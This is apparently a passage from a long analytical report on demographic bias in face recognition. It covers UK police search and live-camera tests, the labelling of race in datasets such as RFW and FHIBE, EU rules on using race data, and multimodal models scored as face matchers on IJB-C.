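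This is true of the totals, but the bias still matters. If searches followed the arrest figures that the laboratory used, black women would be the subject of about 1% of searches but account for 9% of the false top candidates, while white men would be the subject of about 69% of searches and account for 29%.

The laboratory also changed only the searches and left the database balanced. A database built from arrests would contain far more white men and far fewer black women, which would change the number of lookalikes and the risk to each person enrolled. The PND is about a hundred times larger than the test database, and its users search it with CCTV stills, whereas the test images were mostly sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. The test is good evidence that the software performs differently across groups, but it can't show what false positive rates the police get.

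### Who set the threshold

The police added face search to the PND in 2013 and upgraded it in 2021, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), which was published alongside the test. The threshold remains undisclosed. The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, both refused to give it to Wilding and Boffey.

The Home Office says that at the setting police use, the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's test, the overall TPIR was 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85, 99.0% at 0.8 and 99.5% at 0.75. If the Home Office took its figure from that test, the police were probably using a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, which is where the large gaps in false positives begin.

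Internal documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained show that the police had briefly used a higher match threshold. Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to return wrong matches for women, black people and people aged 40 and under. The NPCC ordered a higher threshold, then reversed the decision the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a potential match had dropped from 56% to 14%. According to the documents, the higher threshold significantly reduced the bias but had a significantly negative effect on operations.

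The drop in potential matches doesn't show how many useful leads the police lost, because some of the missing results would have been right and others wrong, and nobody seems to have published the split. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lowered TPIR by about 7 percentage points and removed every false positive. The loss of correct matches would probably be larger with poor CCTV images, so the forces' complaint may have been fair.

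### The replacement software

The Home Office had already chosen a new algorithm from Idemia, one of the developers whose search software showed no detectable gap in false positives in NIST's 2019 study. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers and database. Idemia's software scores matches on a different scale. At any threshold from 3052 to 3981, it found every volunteer who was in the database and made no false matches.

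Some gaps return outside that range. At a threshold of 7727, TPIR was 97.4% for Asian, 95.2% for white and 92.5% for black volunteers. Black women had the lowest rate, 90.2%, whereas the Cognitec software at a threshold of 0.9 missed black men most often. At a threshold of 2010, where the overall FPIR was 5%, only the differences between age groups were significant. This is an improvement on the Cognitec software, which had a large ethnic gap even at an overall FPIR of 2.7%.

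A perfect score also means that the test is too easy to measure any remaining errors. By the rule of thumb given earlier, the true FPIR could be nearly 0.08% even with no errors in 3,914 searches, and it could rise to about 8% with a database a hundred times larger. The test could not detect differences between groups within those limits.

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says that the recommended settings will draw on the laboratory's results and other evidence, and that the police can consider changing them nationally as a matter of operational policy. The police will therefore still be able to make the choice that the NPCC made and then reversed in 2024.

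### Live cameras and the same volunteers

The dataset was first used to test the Metropolitan Police's own software, NEC's NeoFace. The National Physical Laboratory (2023) tested it for searches of old images, for photographs that officers take on a phone, and for live cameras that compare passers-by with a watchlist. Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), the police summary, reports no variation between groups in the first two uses. For live cameras, it says only that the differences are not statistically significant at some settings, which it does not name. Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias cooperation on governance* notes that others have disputed the Metropolitan Police's claim that the study found no significant bias.

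In March 2026 the National Physical Laboratory published a test of another live system, Corsight's Apollo 4. The test used video from 2022 in which each volunteer walked past police cameras in London or Cardiff about ten times among the ordinary crowd. The laboratory ran the footage against a watchlist of about 180,000 photographs, then divided the false positive rates by 10 and 100 to estimate the rates for more realistic lists of 18,000 and 1,800.

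The laboratory reports that some police deployments have used a threshold of 55, but does not say which forces chose it or how long they used it. At that setting, three people triggered seven false alerts. The group averages imply that one black woman triggered five of them, on half of her ten walks. Because so few people were affected, the differences between groups were not significant, and the laboratory considered the system equitable. However, for a watchlist of 18,000, the estimated false alert rate for black women was about 1 in 1,200, while no false alerts were observed for white volunteers.

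This time the laboratory had a firmer definition of which differences matter. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards, suggests that live systems should give fewer than 1 false alert per 1,000 passers-by in most situations. At a threshold of 50, the gap was significant, and with 18,000 photographs on the watchlist, black women's estimated rate was about 1 in 375, so the system failed. With 1,800 photographs, their rate fell to about 1 in 3,700, so the system passed at the same threshold. Black women's rate was just as far above everyone else's in both cases.

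The video also shows how easily testers can mistake a difference between locations for one between demographic groups. The system recognized 84% of volunteers on one day in Oxford Street and 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus, a slightly wider gap than between any two demographic groups. More of the black volunteers came on the Piccadilly day, which helped raise their measured TPIR.

### Regulators and inspectors

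The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, heard about the bias in the PND search only in the week before the results came out. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and the police, and asked for urgent clarity. Some police chiefs had known about the bias for more than a year by then.

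The regulator also audited individual forces. Essex Police had paused its live cameras before the auditors arrived, after finding potential problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that the ICO later judged compliance across forces "inconsistent overall".

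The Home Office's main defence of the PND search was that trained staff check every result. It asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine this. The inspectorate had already supported face recognition, urging forces in 2025 to "fully exploit" it, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

The police inspectors' report came out on 11 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage, quotes the inspectors as finding that some investigators did not know the results were intelligence rather than evidence. Some made too few further enquiries before acting on a match, which led to inappropriate action in a small number of cases. Users also uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. The inspectors said the algorithm was still more likely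 to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

UK police ran 291,341 of these searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. These figures from the inspection appear in *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software. If the police still count matches as they did in 2024, 74% is well above the 14% they got during the month or so when the threshold was higher. A week before the inspectors reported, the government announced new laws on police face recognition and an independent watchdog (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

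## Racial Faces in the Wild and the labelling of race

The volunteers in the UK test stated their own ethnicity. Researchers who test multimodal models for racial gaps rarely have such volunteers, so they reuse existing datasets, most often Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW). RFW divides photographs of celebrities into four groups (Caucasian, African, Asian and Indian), and the celebrities did not choose their own group.

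### Building the dataset

White people make up about 70% of Labeled Faces in the Wild, the older standard test. In *Racial Faces in-the-Wild* (2018), Wang, Deng and colleagues introduced RFW, a test meant to have equal numbers from four groups. They took the photographs from MS-Celeb-1M, a large Microsoft collection of celebrity pictures. According to the catalogue *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), Microsoft later discontinued MS-Celeb-1M because of privacy violations, but researchers still use RFW.

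Wang and colleagues selected Asian and Indian people by the nationality listed in Freebase, an online database of facts. For Caucasians and Africans, they used Face++, a commercial Chinese service that estimates race from a photograph. They kept a person only if Face++ assigned the same race to most of that person's photographs, and they checked some low-confidence images by hand. They also removed anyone they found in two common training sets. Each group has about 10,000 photographs of 3,000 people.

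Comparing every photograph in a group with every other gives about 14,000 genuine pairs and 50 million impostor pairs. For quicker tests, Wang and colleagues picked 3,000 of each kind per group, or 24,000 pairs in all. They used similarity scores from face recognition software to choose difficult pairs. The genuine pairs show people who look different from one photograph to the next, and the impostor pairs show strangers who look alike.

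If the impostor pairs are the most similar ones available, they come from the top 0.006% of the 50 million. The false match rate (FMR) on such pairs will be far higher than the rate among ordinary strangers, so it can't be compared with a figure from NIST. The set is also so small that, by the rule of thumb given earlier, a system that made no false matches on 3,000 pairs could still have a true FMR of 0.1% on pairs of this kind, about 33 times the rate at which NIST sets its thresholds.

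Wang and colleagues tested four commercial services on the difficult pairs. Average accuracy was 90.3% for Caucasian faces, 86.8% for Asian, 86.3% for Indian and 81.9% for African, so the error rate for African faces was nearly double that for Caucasian faces. The two Chinese services, Face++ and Baidu, did much better on Asian faces (92.5% and 90.3%) than Amazon (84.9%) and Microsoft (79.7%), which fits what NIST later found about Chinese algorithms.

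These accuracy figures can hide a gap between groups because each group gets its own threshold. The procedure follows that of Labeled Faces in the Wild, in which researchers normally tune the threshold on pairs from the same test set, but here it is run on each group separately.

Face++ also had the highest accuracy on all four groups, and it had been used to help choose the people in two of them. The faces it could label consistently may also have been easy for it to match, though the result may be a coincidence.

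### What "African" and "Indian" mean

Comparing the Indian and African groups in RFW means comparing a group defined by nationality with one defined by appearance. People are in the Indian group because Freebase listed their nationality as Indian. People are in the African group because Face++ classified them as African in most of their photographs, wherever they came from. A black American actor could therefore be in the African group, while a white South African would probably be in the Caucasian one.

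Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, use "Indian" to show how hard such categories are to define. India's borders come from the partition of a colony, and people on either side of them often look alike. Extending the label to all of South Asia therefore seems reasonable, but the same problem arises at South Asia's borders. Many people in northeast India have features that annotators associate with East Asia, so few annotators would label them "Indian", although a literal reading of the label includes them. The usual four categories also leave no obvious place for Indigenous Americans, Middle Easterners, North Africans or people of mixed descent.

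### Who assigns the label

Other datasets use other kinds of label. For *FairFace* (2019), a set of photographs from a large public image collection, paid annotators looked at each face and assigned it to one of seven racial categories: white, black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern or Latino. Öztürk and colleagues added their own ethnicity labels to the people in IJB-C, a US government benchmark, but their description of the data doesn't include how they decided on them. Participants in Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) reported their own ancestry and skin tone.

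| Data | What the label records | Who or what assigned it |
|---|---|---|
| NIST mugshots | Race | Police |
| NIST's other photographs | Country of birth | Government records |
| UK test volunteers | Ethnicity | The person |
| RFW, Asian and Indian | Nationality | Freebase |
| RFW, Caucasian and African | Appearance | Face++ |
| FairFace | Appearance | Paid annotators |
| IJB-C in the 2026 test | Ethnicity | The researchers |
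| FHIBE | Ancestry and skin tone | The person |

A man born in London to parents from Kerala, in southern India, could be labelled differently under these methods. NIST's method would record his birthplace as the UK. He would probably have called himself Asian in the UK test. An annotator for FairFace might label him Indian, but the search that produced RFW's Indian group would miss him if Freebase listed only his British nationality. He could report ancestry from Southern Asia in FHIBE, along with his skin tone.

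Which of these labels is best depends on the purpose of the audit. Khan and Fu cite the argument that researchers can't ignore racial categories, because people treat others according to the race they see in them. An appearance label suits a study of that treatment. Self-reported ethnicity is better for studying how a system serves people who consider themselves part of a community. Where there has been little migration, country of birth may be a better guide to which faces resemble each other.

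### How far the labels agree

Khan and Fu compared four datasets that all use the categories black, white, Asian and South Asian: RFW, FairFace, LAOFIW and Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW). They trained a separate image classifier on each dataset's labels, then had every classifier label the faces in all four. If the categories meant the same thing in every dataset, a classifier trained on one should do nearly as well on the others.

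The classifier trained on RFW matched the labels of 93% of the RFW faces held back from training, but only 75% of the FairFace labels. The one trained on BFW fell from 90% to 64%. To measure agreement among all four classifiers, Khan and Fu used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On RFW's faces, kappa was 0.90 for the black group, 0.75 for Asian, 0.73 for white and 0.63 for South Asian. Across the four datasets, agreement was lowest for white faces, at about 0.62.

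Khan and Fu tested whether the classifiers disagreed because each had seen too few kinds of face. They split each dataset into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. For every dataset except LAOFIW, classifiers trained on the same dataset agreed with one another more than classifiers trained on different datasets did, even though each had only a third of the training data. This suggests that the annotators of different datasets followed different rules. The improvement was small, though. On RFW's faces, average kappa rose only from 0.73 to 0.75.

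Khan and Fu also collected photographs from eight ethnic groups. The classifiers agreed almost perfectly on the race of Koreans (0.96) and Icelanders (0.94), and nearly as well on that of Gambians (0.89). They agreed much less on Ethiopians (0.58), Sardinians (0.49), Filipinos (0.47) and the Balochi of western South Asia (0.35). Each group had only 27 to 49 photographs, so the exact values are uncertain, but the differences are large.

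Khan and Fu conclude that the high agreement on black faces reflects a narrow stereotype of who counts as black. This is plausible because, when building RFW, Wang and colleagues discarded people whom Face++ could not label consistently. If Ethiopians were often among them, results on RFW's African group are weak evidence of how well a system recognizes Ethiopians.

Finer racial categories are even harder to label. In photographs from Twitter, the media and protests, a classifier trained on FairFace correctly labelled an average of 93% of white people, 82% of black people and 61% of Indians, but only 38% of Southeast Asians and 25% of Latinos. Researchers nevertheless use this classifier to label other datasets. *Reliable and Reproducible Demographic Inference for Fairness in Face Analysis* (2025) criticises fairness studies for largely taking such automatic labels for granted, and proposes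 judging labelling software on fairness and robustness as well as accuracy.

### What wrong labels do to a gap

Suppose impostor pairs from group A have a true FMR of 1% and those from group B 0.1%, with equal numbers of each. If 10% of the pairs in each group carry the other group's label at random, the measured rates are:

- Group A: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 0.1% = 0.91%
- Group B: 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.19%

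The tenfold gap looks less than fivefold. Most of the change comes from group B, whose rate nearly doubles because it now includes a few pairs with ten times the group's original rate.

This calculation assumes that mislabelling moves whole pairs from one group to the other. In practice, annotators mislabel individual people, who are then paired with strangers from the other group. If 10% of people have the wrong label, 81% of the pairs labelled A are actually two people from A, 1% are two people from B, and 18% are mixed. If the system never matches a mixed pair, both measured rates fall by roughly a tenth to a fifth, and the ratio stays close to nine. The simpler calculation suits searches and classification better, because each result in those tasks belongs to one person.

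Errors that are not random can do almost anything to the gap, as the last two rows of this table show.

| Labelling | FMR, A | FMR, B | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels correct | 1.00% | 0.10% | 10 |
| 10% of pairs swapped at random | 0.91% | 0.19% | 4.8 |
| 10% of people swapped at random | 0.81% | 0.09% | 8.9 |
| A's least typical fifth left out | 1.20% | 0.10% | 12 |
| A's most error-prone tenth labelled B | 0.50% | 0.59% | 0.85 |

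In the fourth row, a fifth of A's pairs show people whose race the labelling software classifies as ambiguous. The system's FMR is 0.2% on these pairs and 1.2% on the rest. Leaving out the ambiguous people, much as Wang and colleagues did, therefore widens the gap between groups.

In the last row, a tenth of A's pairs have an FMR of 5.5% and the rest have an FMR of 0.5%. If the pairs with the higher rate are all labelled B, group B appears to have more false matches. This extreme case is invented, but a poor photograph can easily cause both a wrong label and a false match.

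Khan and Fu's results suggest that real labelling errors are far from random. RFW and BFW have several photographs of each person, and the classifiers' disagreements were concentrated on particular people. An auditor therefore can't assume that labelling errors only make a gap look smaller.

### Equal numbers, unequal photographs

Even with perfect labels, photograph quality may differ between groups. BFW contains 20,000 photographs of 800 people, divided equally between four races and two sexes. The photographs come from VGGFace2, a larger collection of pictures from the web. The 2020 study described earlier, which gave each subgroup its own threshold, was based on BFW.

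Wu and Bowyer (2023), in *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?*, argue that this sort of balance does little to make a test fair. They drew samples of 200, 100 and 50 people per group, with different numbers of photographs of each person, and the distributions of similarity scores barely changed. One group's photographs can be harder to match than another's even when the numbers are equal, though larger numbers make an estimate more precise.

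They argue that head pose, brightness, image quality and whether the photographs show the person named matter more. In BFW, average brightness ranged from below 10 to above 220 (on a scale that normally ends at 255), so some faces were almost black and others washed out. VGGFace2 also had photographs of different people under one name, so a system that correctly tells them apart is scored as making a false non-match.

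Wu and Bowyer then built a stricter set, BA-test, from the same VGGFace2 collection. They kept mostly frontal, well-lit and sharp photographs, and used software to remove misfiled ones. In each dataset, they set the threshold so that white men had the same FMR. The table shows the other groups' FMRs as multiples of the white men's.

| Group | BFW | BA-test |
|---|---|---|
| White women | 8 | 2.4 |
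| Black men | 16 | 5 |
| Black women | 36 | 30 |
| Indian men | 32 | 14 |
| Indian women | 33 | 25 |
| Asian men | 23 | 10 |
| Asian women | 53 | 16 |

Large gaps remain in the stricter set, so poor photographs don't fully explain them. But Asian women drop from the highest rate to the third highest, and black women now have the highest. Some of this change may come from the labels, because Wu and Bowyer used the FairFace classifier to assign race in BA-test.

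If cameras often underexpose dark skin, dark-skinned people will get worse photographs in real use, and removing the bad photographs from a test will hide the resulting errors. A set like BA-test measures how an algorithm performs on equally good images, so an auditor who wants to know how it performs on people at a border gate needs images from that gate.

Wang and colleagues reported that pose, age and sex were similarly distributed across the four groups in RFW, again according to Face++. Wu and Bowyer list RFW as unbalanced in pose, brightness and image quality, but they plotted measurements of other datasets. Whether pose is balanced in RFW seems unsettled, and Wang and colleagues did not report brightness or image quality.

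These problems also affect tests that give the same photographs to multimodal models. Elobaid (2026), in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, tested four models on pairs from BFW. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, now several versions old, judged 90% of pairs correctly overall, but its accuracy ranged from 80.1% for Asian women to 94.5% for black women and white men. Asian women also had the most false matches in Wu and Bowyer's test on BFW, and the photographs may account for part of the gap in both tests.

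### Skin tone instead of race

Some researchers label skin tone instead of race. The older Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to describe how skin reacts to the sun, has six types, from I (palest) to VI (darkest). *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026), a study of image generators, explains that this scale was developed mainly on white populations and represents darker skin poorly. The newer Monk scale has ten shades chosen to cover the range of human skin more evenly.

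Raters don't always agree when they label skin. Elobaid cites research in which even trained dermatologists agreed only moderately about Fitzpatrick types. But Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet*, report high agreement between raters on skin tone as it appears in a photograph. The FHIBE team gave workers colour palettes and had each supplier label the same 70 images three times.

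Balestrio cites experiments in which lighting, camera and background shifted apparent skin tone by more than one step on the Monk scale. Raters can therefore agree on the shade in a photograph and still be wrong about the person's skin tone, for example if a flash lightened the face. Software that measures the colour has the same problem unless it can correct for the light.

Multimodal models can now supply these labels cheaply. Elobaid asked the four models for Fitzpatrick skin types and counted an answer as correct if it was within one type of the dataset's label. On two video datasets, Gemini scored 90% and 88%, while the other three models, from Microsoft, Alibaba and Google, scored between 43% and 54%.

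Those three scores are about what guessing would produce. With equal numbers of people in the six types, someone who always answered "III" would be right for types II, III and IV, which is 50%. Picking a type at random would be right 16 times in 36, or 44%. A model can therefore score about 50% under this scoring without any useful ability to judge skin tone.

Results for geography were similar. Gemini correctly identified which of seven countries a person came from 83% of the time, while the other models did so between 18% and 39% of the time. Gemini's labels might be good enough for a rough first check, but using a model to label the same people it is tested on risks the kind of non-random error shown in the earlier table, because the model may both mislabel and wrongly match a face it misreads.

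Supporters of using skin tone instead of race argue that skin tone can be measured on a continuous scale, whereas racial categories change with time and place. Measuring it also avoids forcing people of mixed descent into a category. And skin tone relates directly to one known cause of error, since a camera that underexposes dark skin loses detail that the software uses.

However, skin tone doesn't describe the shape of a face. One search algorithm in NIST's tests had far more false positives for East Asian women than for Eastern European women, two groups whose skin tones overlap. Matching impostors by skin tone alone would also pair southern Indians with West Africans, who are often easy to tell apart, so the FMR would look too low. A test for discrimination also needs race labels, because people discriminate by race rather than by measured skin tone.

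The two labels are therefore useful for studying different errors, and an auditor who can collect both should do so. Skin tone, with a measure of brightness, can help explain why a system fails to match two photographs of the same person. Ancestry or region of birth is usually more useful for studying false matches, because it is a better guide to which strangers look alike.

### Ancestry reported by the people themselves

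FHIBE records both. Sony AI released it in November 2025, with a paper in *Nature*, as an alternative to photographs taken from the web without permission. The dataset has 10,318 photographs from 81 countries and territories, according to Sony AI's *What is FHIBE?*. The photographs show 1,981 people, by the count in Hutiri and Hoag's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (2025). The suppliers had to pay participants at least the local minimum wage, and participants can withdraw their consent.

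Participants reported their pronouns, age, nationality, ancestry, natural skin tone and skin tone on the day. The team avoided the words "race" and "ethnicity", which it considers socially constructed, and let people choose more than one region of ancestry. It could not verify these answers and checked them only for systematic mistakes. A self-reported label records what people believe or choose to say about themselves, and two people with the same grandparents may answer differently.

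The sample is broad but not representative of the world's population. It overrepresents people of African and Asian ancestry and underrepresents older people and those with lighter skin. Participants had to pass a short English test, and the team excluded several groups, including children and residents of mainland China and four US states.

FHIBE is also small for measuring false matches, with 1,824 people in the version with aligned faces. The team had planned for 50 groups by age, pronouns and ancestry, which would leave about 36 people in each. Those 36 people would form 630 pairs, not counting repeat photographs, so finding no false matches would still be consistent with a true FMR of nearly 0.5%. With ten larger groups, that upper limit would be about 0.02%, still several times NIST's target.

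*FHIBE*, the team's article on a Springer Nature website, reports that models for detecting, matching and analysing people tended to work better for younger people and those with lighter skin, though results varied by model and task. The verification models it tested included ArcFace, a widely used face matcher. Engadget's *Sony has a new benchmark for ethical AI* reports that some models were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns, which the team linked to greater variation in those people's hairstyles. A new haircut makes two photographs of the same person look less alike, so this explanation would fit a gap in false non-matches.

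The team also tested two models that handle images and text. CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits an image, assigned some people the wrong gender because of their hairstyle or presentation. BLIP-2, which answers questions about images, disproportionately placed people of African ancestry in rural settings and associated them with crime. A face matching test would have missed these problems because models don't have to describe anyone in it.

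Sony's terms forbid training race or gender classifiers on the data, according to the project's leader in AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025). The labels that let an auditor find a gap could also help someone build software that classifies people by ancestry.

### Race data under EU law

EU law treats racial or ethnic origin as a special category of personal data, which organizations may process only on limited grounds. Article 10(5) of the 2024 AI Act provided one such ground by letting providers of high-risk AI systems use this data, in exceptional cases, to detect and correct bias.

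The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted that paragraph and created a wider exception in a new Article 4a. The change took effect on 27 July 2026. The exception also covers organizations that deploy high-risk systems, and the providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. A company that offers a general-purpose multimodal model can therefore use race data to test it, even if the model isn't part of a high-risk system.

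The reason given in the regulation is that bias can also arise from the way an organization uses a system, or in systems outside the high-risk category. In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies asked lawmakers to limit such processing to what is strictly necessary and to define its scope clearly, as National Law Review reported. The final text requires strict necessity. For the newly covered organizations, the suspected bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 4a does not require these organizations to look for such bias.

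The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the conditions in full. A company must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. It must limit reuse, protect the data with measures such as pseudonyms, control who sees the data and record why the data was necessary.

Two further conditions make outside audits difficult. The company must not pass the race data to other parties or give them access, so it can't rely on Article 4a to publish a labelled dataset or give one to an independent auditor. It must also delete the data once it corrects the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Researchers who are neither providers nor deployers need another legal ground, such as the consent Sony obtained for FHIBE.

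## Multimodal models scored as face matchers on the IJB-C benchmark

In March 2026, Öztürk and colleagues tested multimodal models for demographic gaps on two datasets, RFW and IJB-C. Their IJB-C test closely follows the method of a face recognition audit. They set thresholds on the scores the models gave and compared the groups' false match rates (FMRs) at the same threshold.

### From photographs to a score

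IJB-C contains 31,334 still photographs and 117,542 video frames of 3,531 people. The benchmark groups them into templates, each with one to several hundred images of one person. A comparison tests whether two templates show the same person.

The nine open models have between 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Eight are general-purpose models from the Idefics, LLaVA, Ovis, Qwen and Valley families. The ninth, FaceLLM-8B, had extra training on face analysis. The researchers gave the models no further training and no worked examples.

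The researchers prompted the model to rate the likelihood of a match from 0 to 100 for each pair of images. To score a comparison between two templates, they averaged the ratings for every pairing of their images, so a template with three images and one with four required 12 ratings. They rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and tried 201 thresholds, spaced 0.005 apart.

They then computed four measures of the gap in FMR between groups: the difference between the highest and lowest group rates, the ratio of the highest to the lowest, the ratio of the highest to the geometric mean, and the Gini coefficient. They computed each at the threshold for the overall equal error rate (EER) and at overall FMRs of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. Even the lowest of these FMRs is about 33 times the one NIST uses.

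The full benchmark was too large to run, so the researchers drew 10,000 comparisons. About 5,000 were between two Caucasian templates, 800 between two East Asian templates, 700 between two South Asian templates and 670 between two African templates. Another 2,750 paired templates from different ethnic groups. Each model scored between 7,200 and 9,990 of the comparisons. The groups were not split by sex and ethnicity together, so an African man compared with an African woman counts as an ordinary impostor pair. Such pairs are easier to tell apart than NIST's demographically matched impostors.

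### Error rates by group

The table gives the EERs in percent, with each group's figure taken at its own threshold.

| Model | All | African | Caucasian | East Asian | South Asian | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceLLM-8B | 5.13 | 4.65 | 5.53 | 4.31 | 3.98 | 5.37 | 4.82 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 8.54 | 6.34 | 9.14 | 7.49 | 5.97 | 8.28 | 8.17 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.43 | 9.24 | 11.07 | 10.38 | 8.13 | 10.99 | 9.38 |
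| Idefics3-8B | 11.21 | 8.79 | 11.90 | 10.72 | 8.85 | 12.46 | 9.98 |
| Valley2 | 16.17 | 16.03 | 15.26 | 19.91 | 13.99 | 16.83 | 15.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.89 | 23.59 | 22.18 | 22.86 | 23.46 | 23.17 | 22.05 |
| Ovis1.5-8B | 30.89 | 32.71 | 30.35 | 31.30 | 32.67 | 30.18 | 31.65 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 33.69 | 29.75 | 35.78 | 34.00 | 29.36 | 35.63 | 31.86 |

Guessing would give an EER of 50%, so even the weakest model had some ability to match faces. The best was still far from usable. At an FMR of 1%, FaceLLM-8B missed 28% of genuine pairs, and at 0.1% it missed 76%. AdaFace, a dedicated face matcher, missed under 5% on IJB-C at an FMR of 0.01%, according to Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models*. (Sony is the first author's surname here, not the company behind FHIBE.)

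The Caucasian group had the highest EER in five of the eight models, including the four most accurate. Öztürk and colleagues call this the opposite of what studies typically report for traditional face recognition, but the EERs don't show a reversal. Each group's EER is calculated at that group's own threshold, whereas NIST found more false matches among African and Asian people when all groups shared the same threshold.

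Both findings can be true of the same system. In the invented system from the first section, group B had an impostor mean of 0.5 and a genuine mean of 5.5. Add a group E with an impostor mean of 0 and a genuine mean of 4.6:

| Group | EER at own threshold | FMR at shared threshold of 3 | FNMR at shared threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.62% | 0.62% | 0.62% |
| E | 1.07% | 0.135% | 5.48% |

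Group E has the worse EER, but group B has more than four times as many false matches. If group E were Caucasians, the models would have the usual bias in false matches along with a high EER for Caucasians.

The four FMR measures use shared thresholds, but they give only the size of the gap, not which group has the highest rate. At the threshold for the overall EER, the highest group FMR was between 1.35 and 2.38 times the lowest. These ratios are smaller than NIST's tenfold gaps, but the thresholds were very lenient, and ratios usually grow as the threshold rises. The study has no equivalent summary of gaps in false non-matches, so readers can't tell from the tables whether the high Caucasian EERs come from matching different people or from failing to match two images of the same person.

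Some of the EER gaps may also be due to chance. FaceLLM-8B's EER is 0.9 percentage points higher for Caucasian faces than for African faces, but with 670 comparisons the African figure has a standard error of at least 0.8 points. Chance is a less likely explanation for Qwen2-VL-7B's gap of 2.8 points. Even a real gap might come from the templates, since one group's templates may contain more images than another's, and averaging over more images gives steadier scores.

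### Gender gaps and ethnicity gaps

The equal error rates (EERs) for women and men differed by between 0.1 and 3.8 percentage points. In every model, this difference was smaller than the range across the four ethnic groups. Öztürk and colleagues conclude that gender gaps were smaller in all models and at all thresholds, but their false match rate (FMR) figures include exceptions. For Idefics3-8B, the gender gap is larger than the ethnicity gap on all four measures, both at the EER threshold and at an FMR of 10%.

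The comparison also favours gender, because chance inflates the gap among four ethnic groups more than the gap between two genders. If all the groups were the same size, chance alone would spread four groups about 1.8 times as far apart as two. Most of the ethnic groups here were much smaller than the gender groups, so their results were noisier.

Another problem with the Gini coefficients is that Öztürk and colleagues leave out the correction for the number of groups, n ÷ (n − 1), so the highest possible value is 0.75 for four ethnic groups and 0.5 for two genders. With the correction, the gender coefficient at an FMR of 10% is higher than the ethnicity coefficient in three of the eight models instead of two. The third is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose published coefficients of 0.123 for gender and 0.134 for ethnicity become 0.246 and 0.179.

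### Too few distinct scores

The researchers dropped LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, which gave only two different scores in the whole test. Idefics3-8B and Ovis1.5 had no threshold that gave an FMR of 1%, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B had none for the stricter rate of 0.1%. According to the study's table, five models reached 0.1%.

This happens because a threshold can only separate scores that differ. Take an invented model that gives impostor pairs one of four answers:

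| Answer | Share of impostor pairs | FMR with the threshold at this answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 100% |
| 20 | 20% | 30% |
| 80 | 7% | 10% |
| 90 | 3% | 3% |

An auditor who wants an FMR of 1% must set the threshold above 90, where the FMR drops to zero. If 90 is also the model's highest score for genuine pairs, no pairs match at that threshold. Smaller threshold steps don't help, because no pair scores between 80 and 90 or above 90.

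Averaging over many image pairs produces scores between the few values a model gives. A model that only answers 20 or 90 can produce 13 different averages from 12 image pairs. When each template has a single image, as in a comparison resembling a passport check, there is only one score and nothing to average.

### Infinite ratios

All five models that reached an overall FMR of 0.1% had at least one ethnic group with no false matches at that setting. The ratio of the highest group FMR to the lowest was therefore infinite for each model, as was the ratio of the highest to the geometric mean.

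The Gini coefficient could still be calculated, but it was not very informative. For Qwen2-VL-7B and Valley2 it was 0.750, the maximum for four groups without the correction. This means that all the within-group false matches fell in one group, but a single false match in the entire test would give the same value.

That group was probably the Caucasian one. The group's FMR rounds to 0.1%, and one false match would round to more than that in any group with fewer than 667 impostor pairs. None of the other groups had more than 800 comparisons, including genuine pairs. But the Caucasian group had by far the most pairs, so it was also the most likely to have any false matches. This is therefore poor evidence that the models confuse Caucasian faces more often.

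### A weak model that looks fair

At an FMR of 10%, Qwen2-VL-2B had the lowest ethnicity Gini coefficient of the eight models (0.068, compared with 0.099 for FaceLLM-8B), which made it the fairest by this measure. But it recognized only 40% of genuine pairs at that FMR, while FaceLLM-8B recognized 98%.

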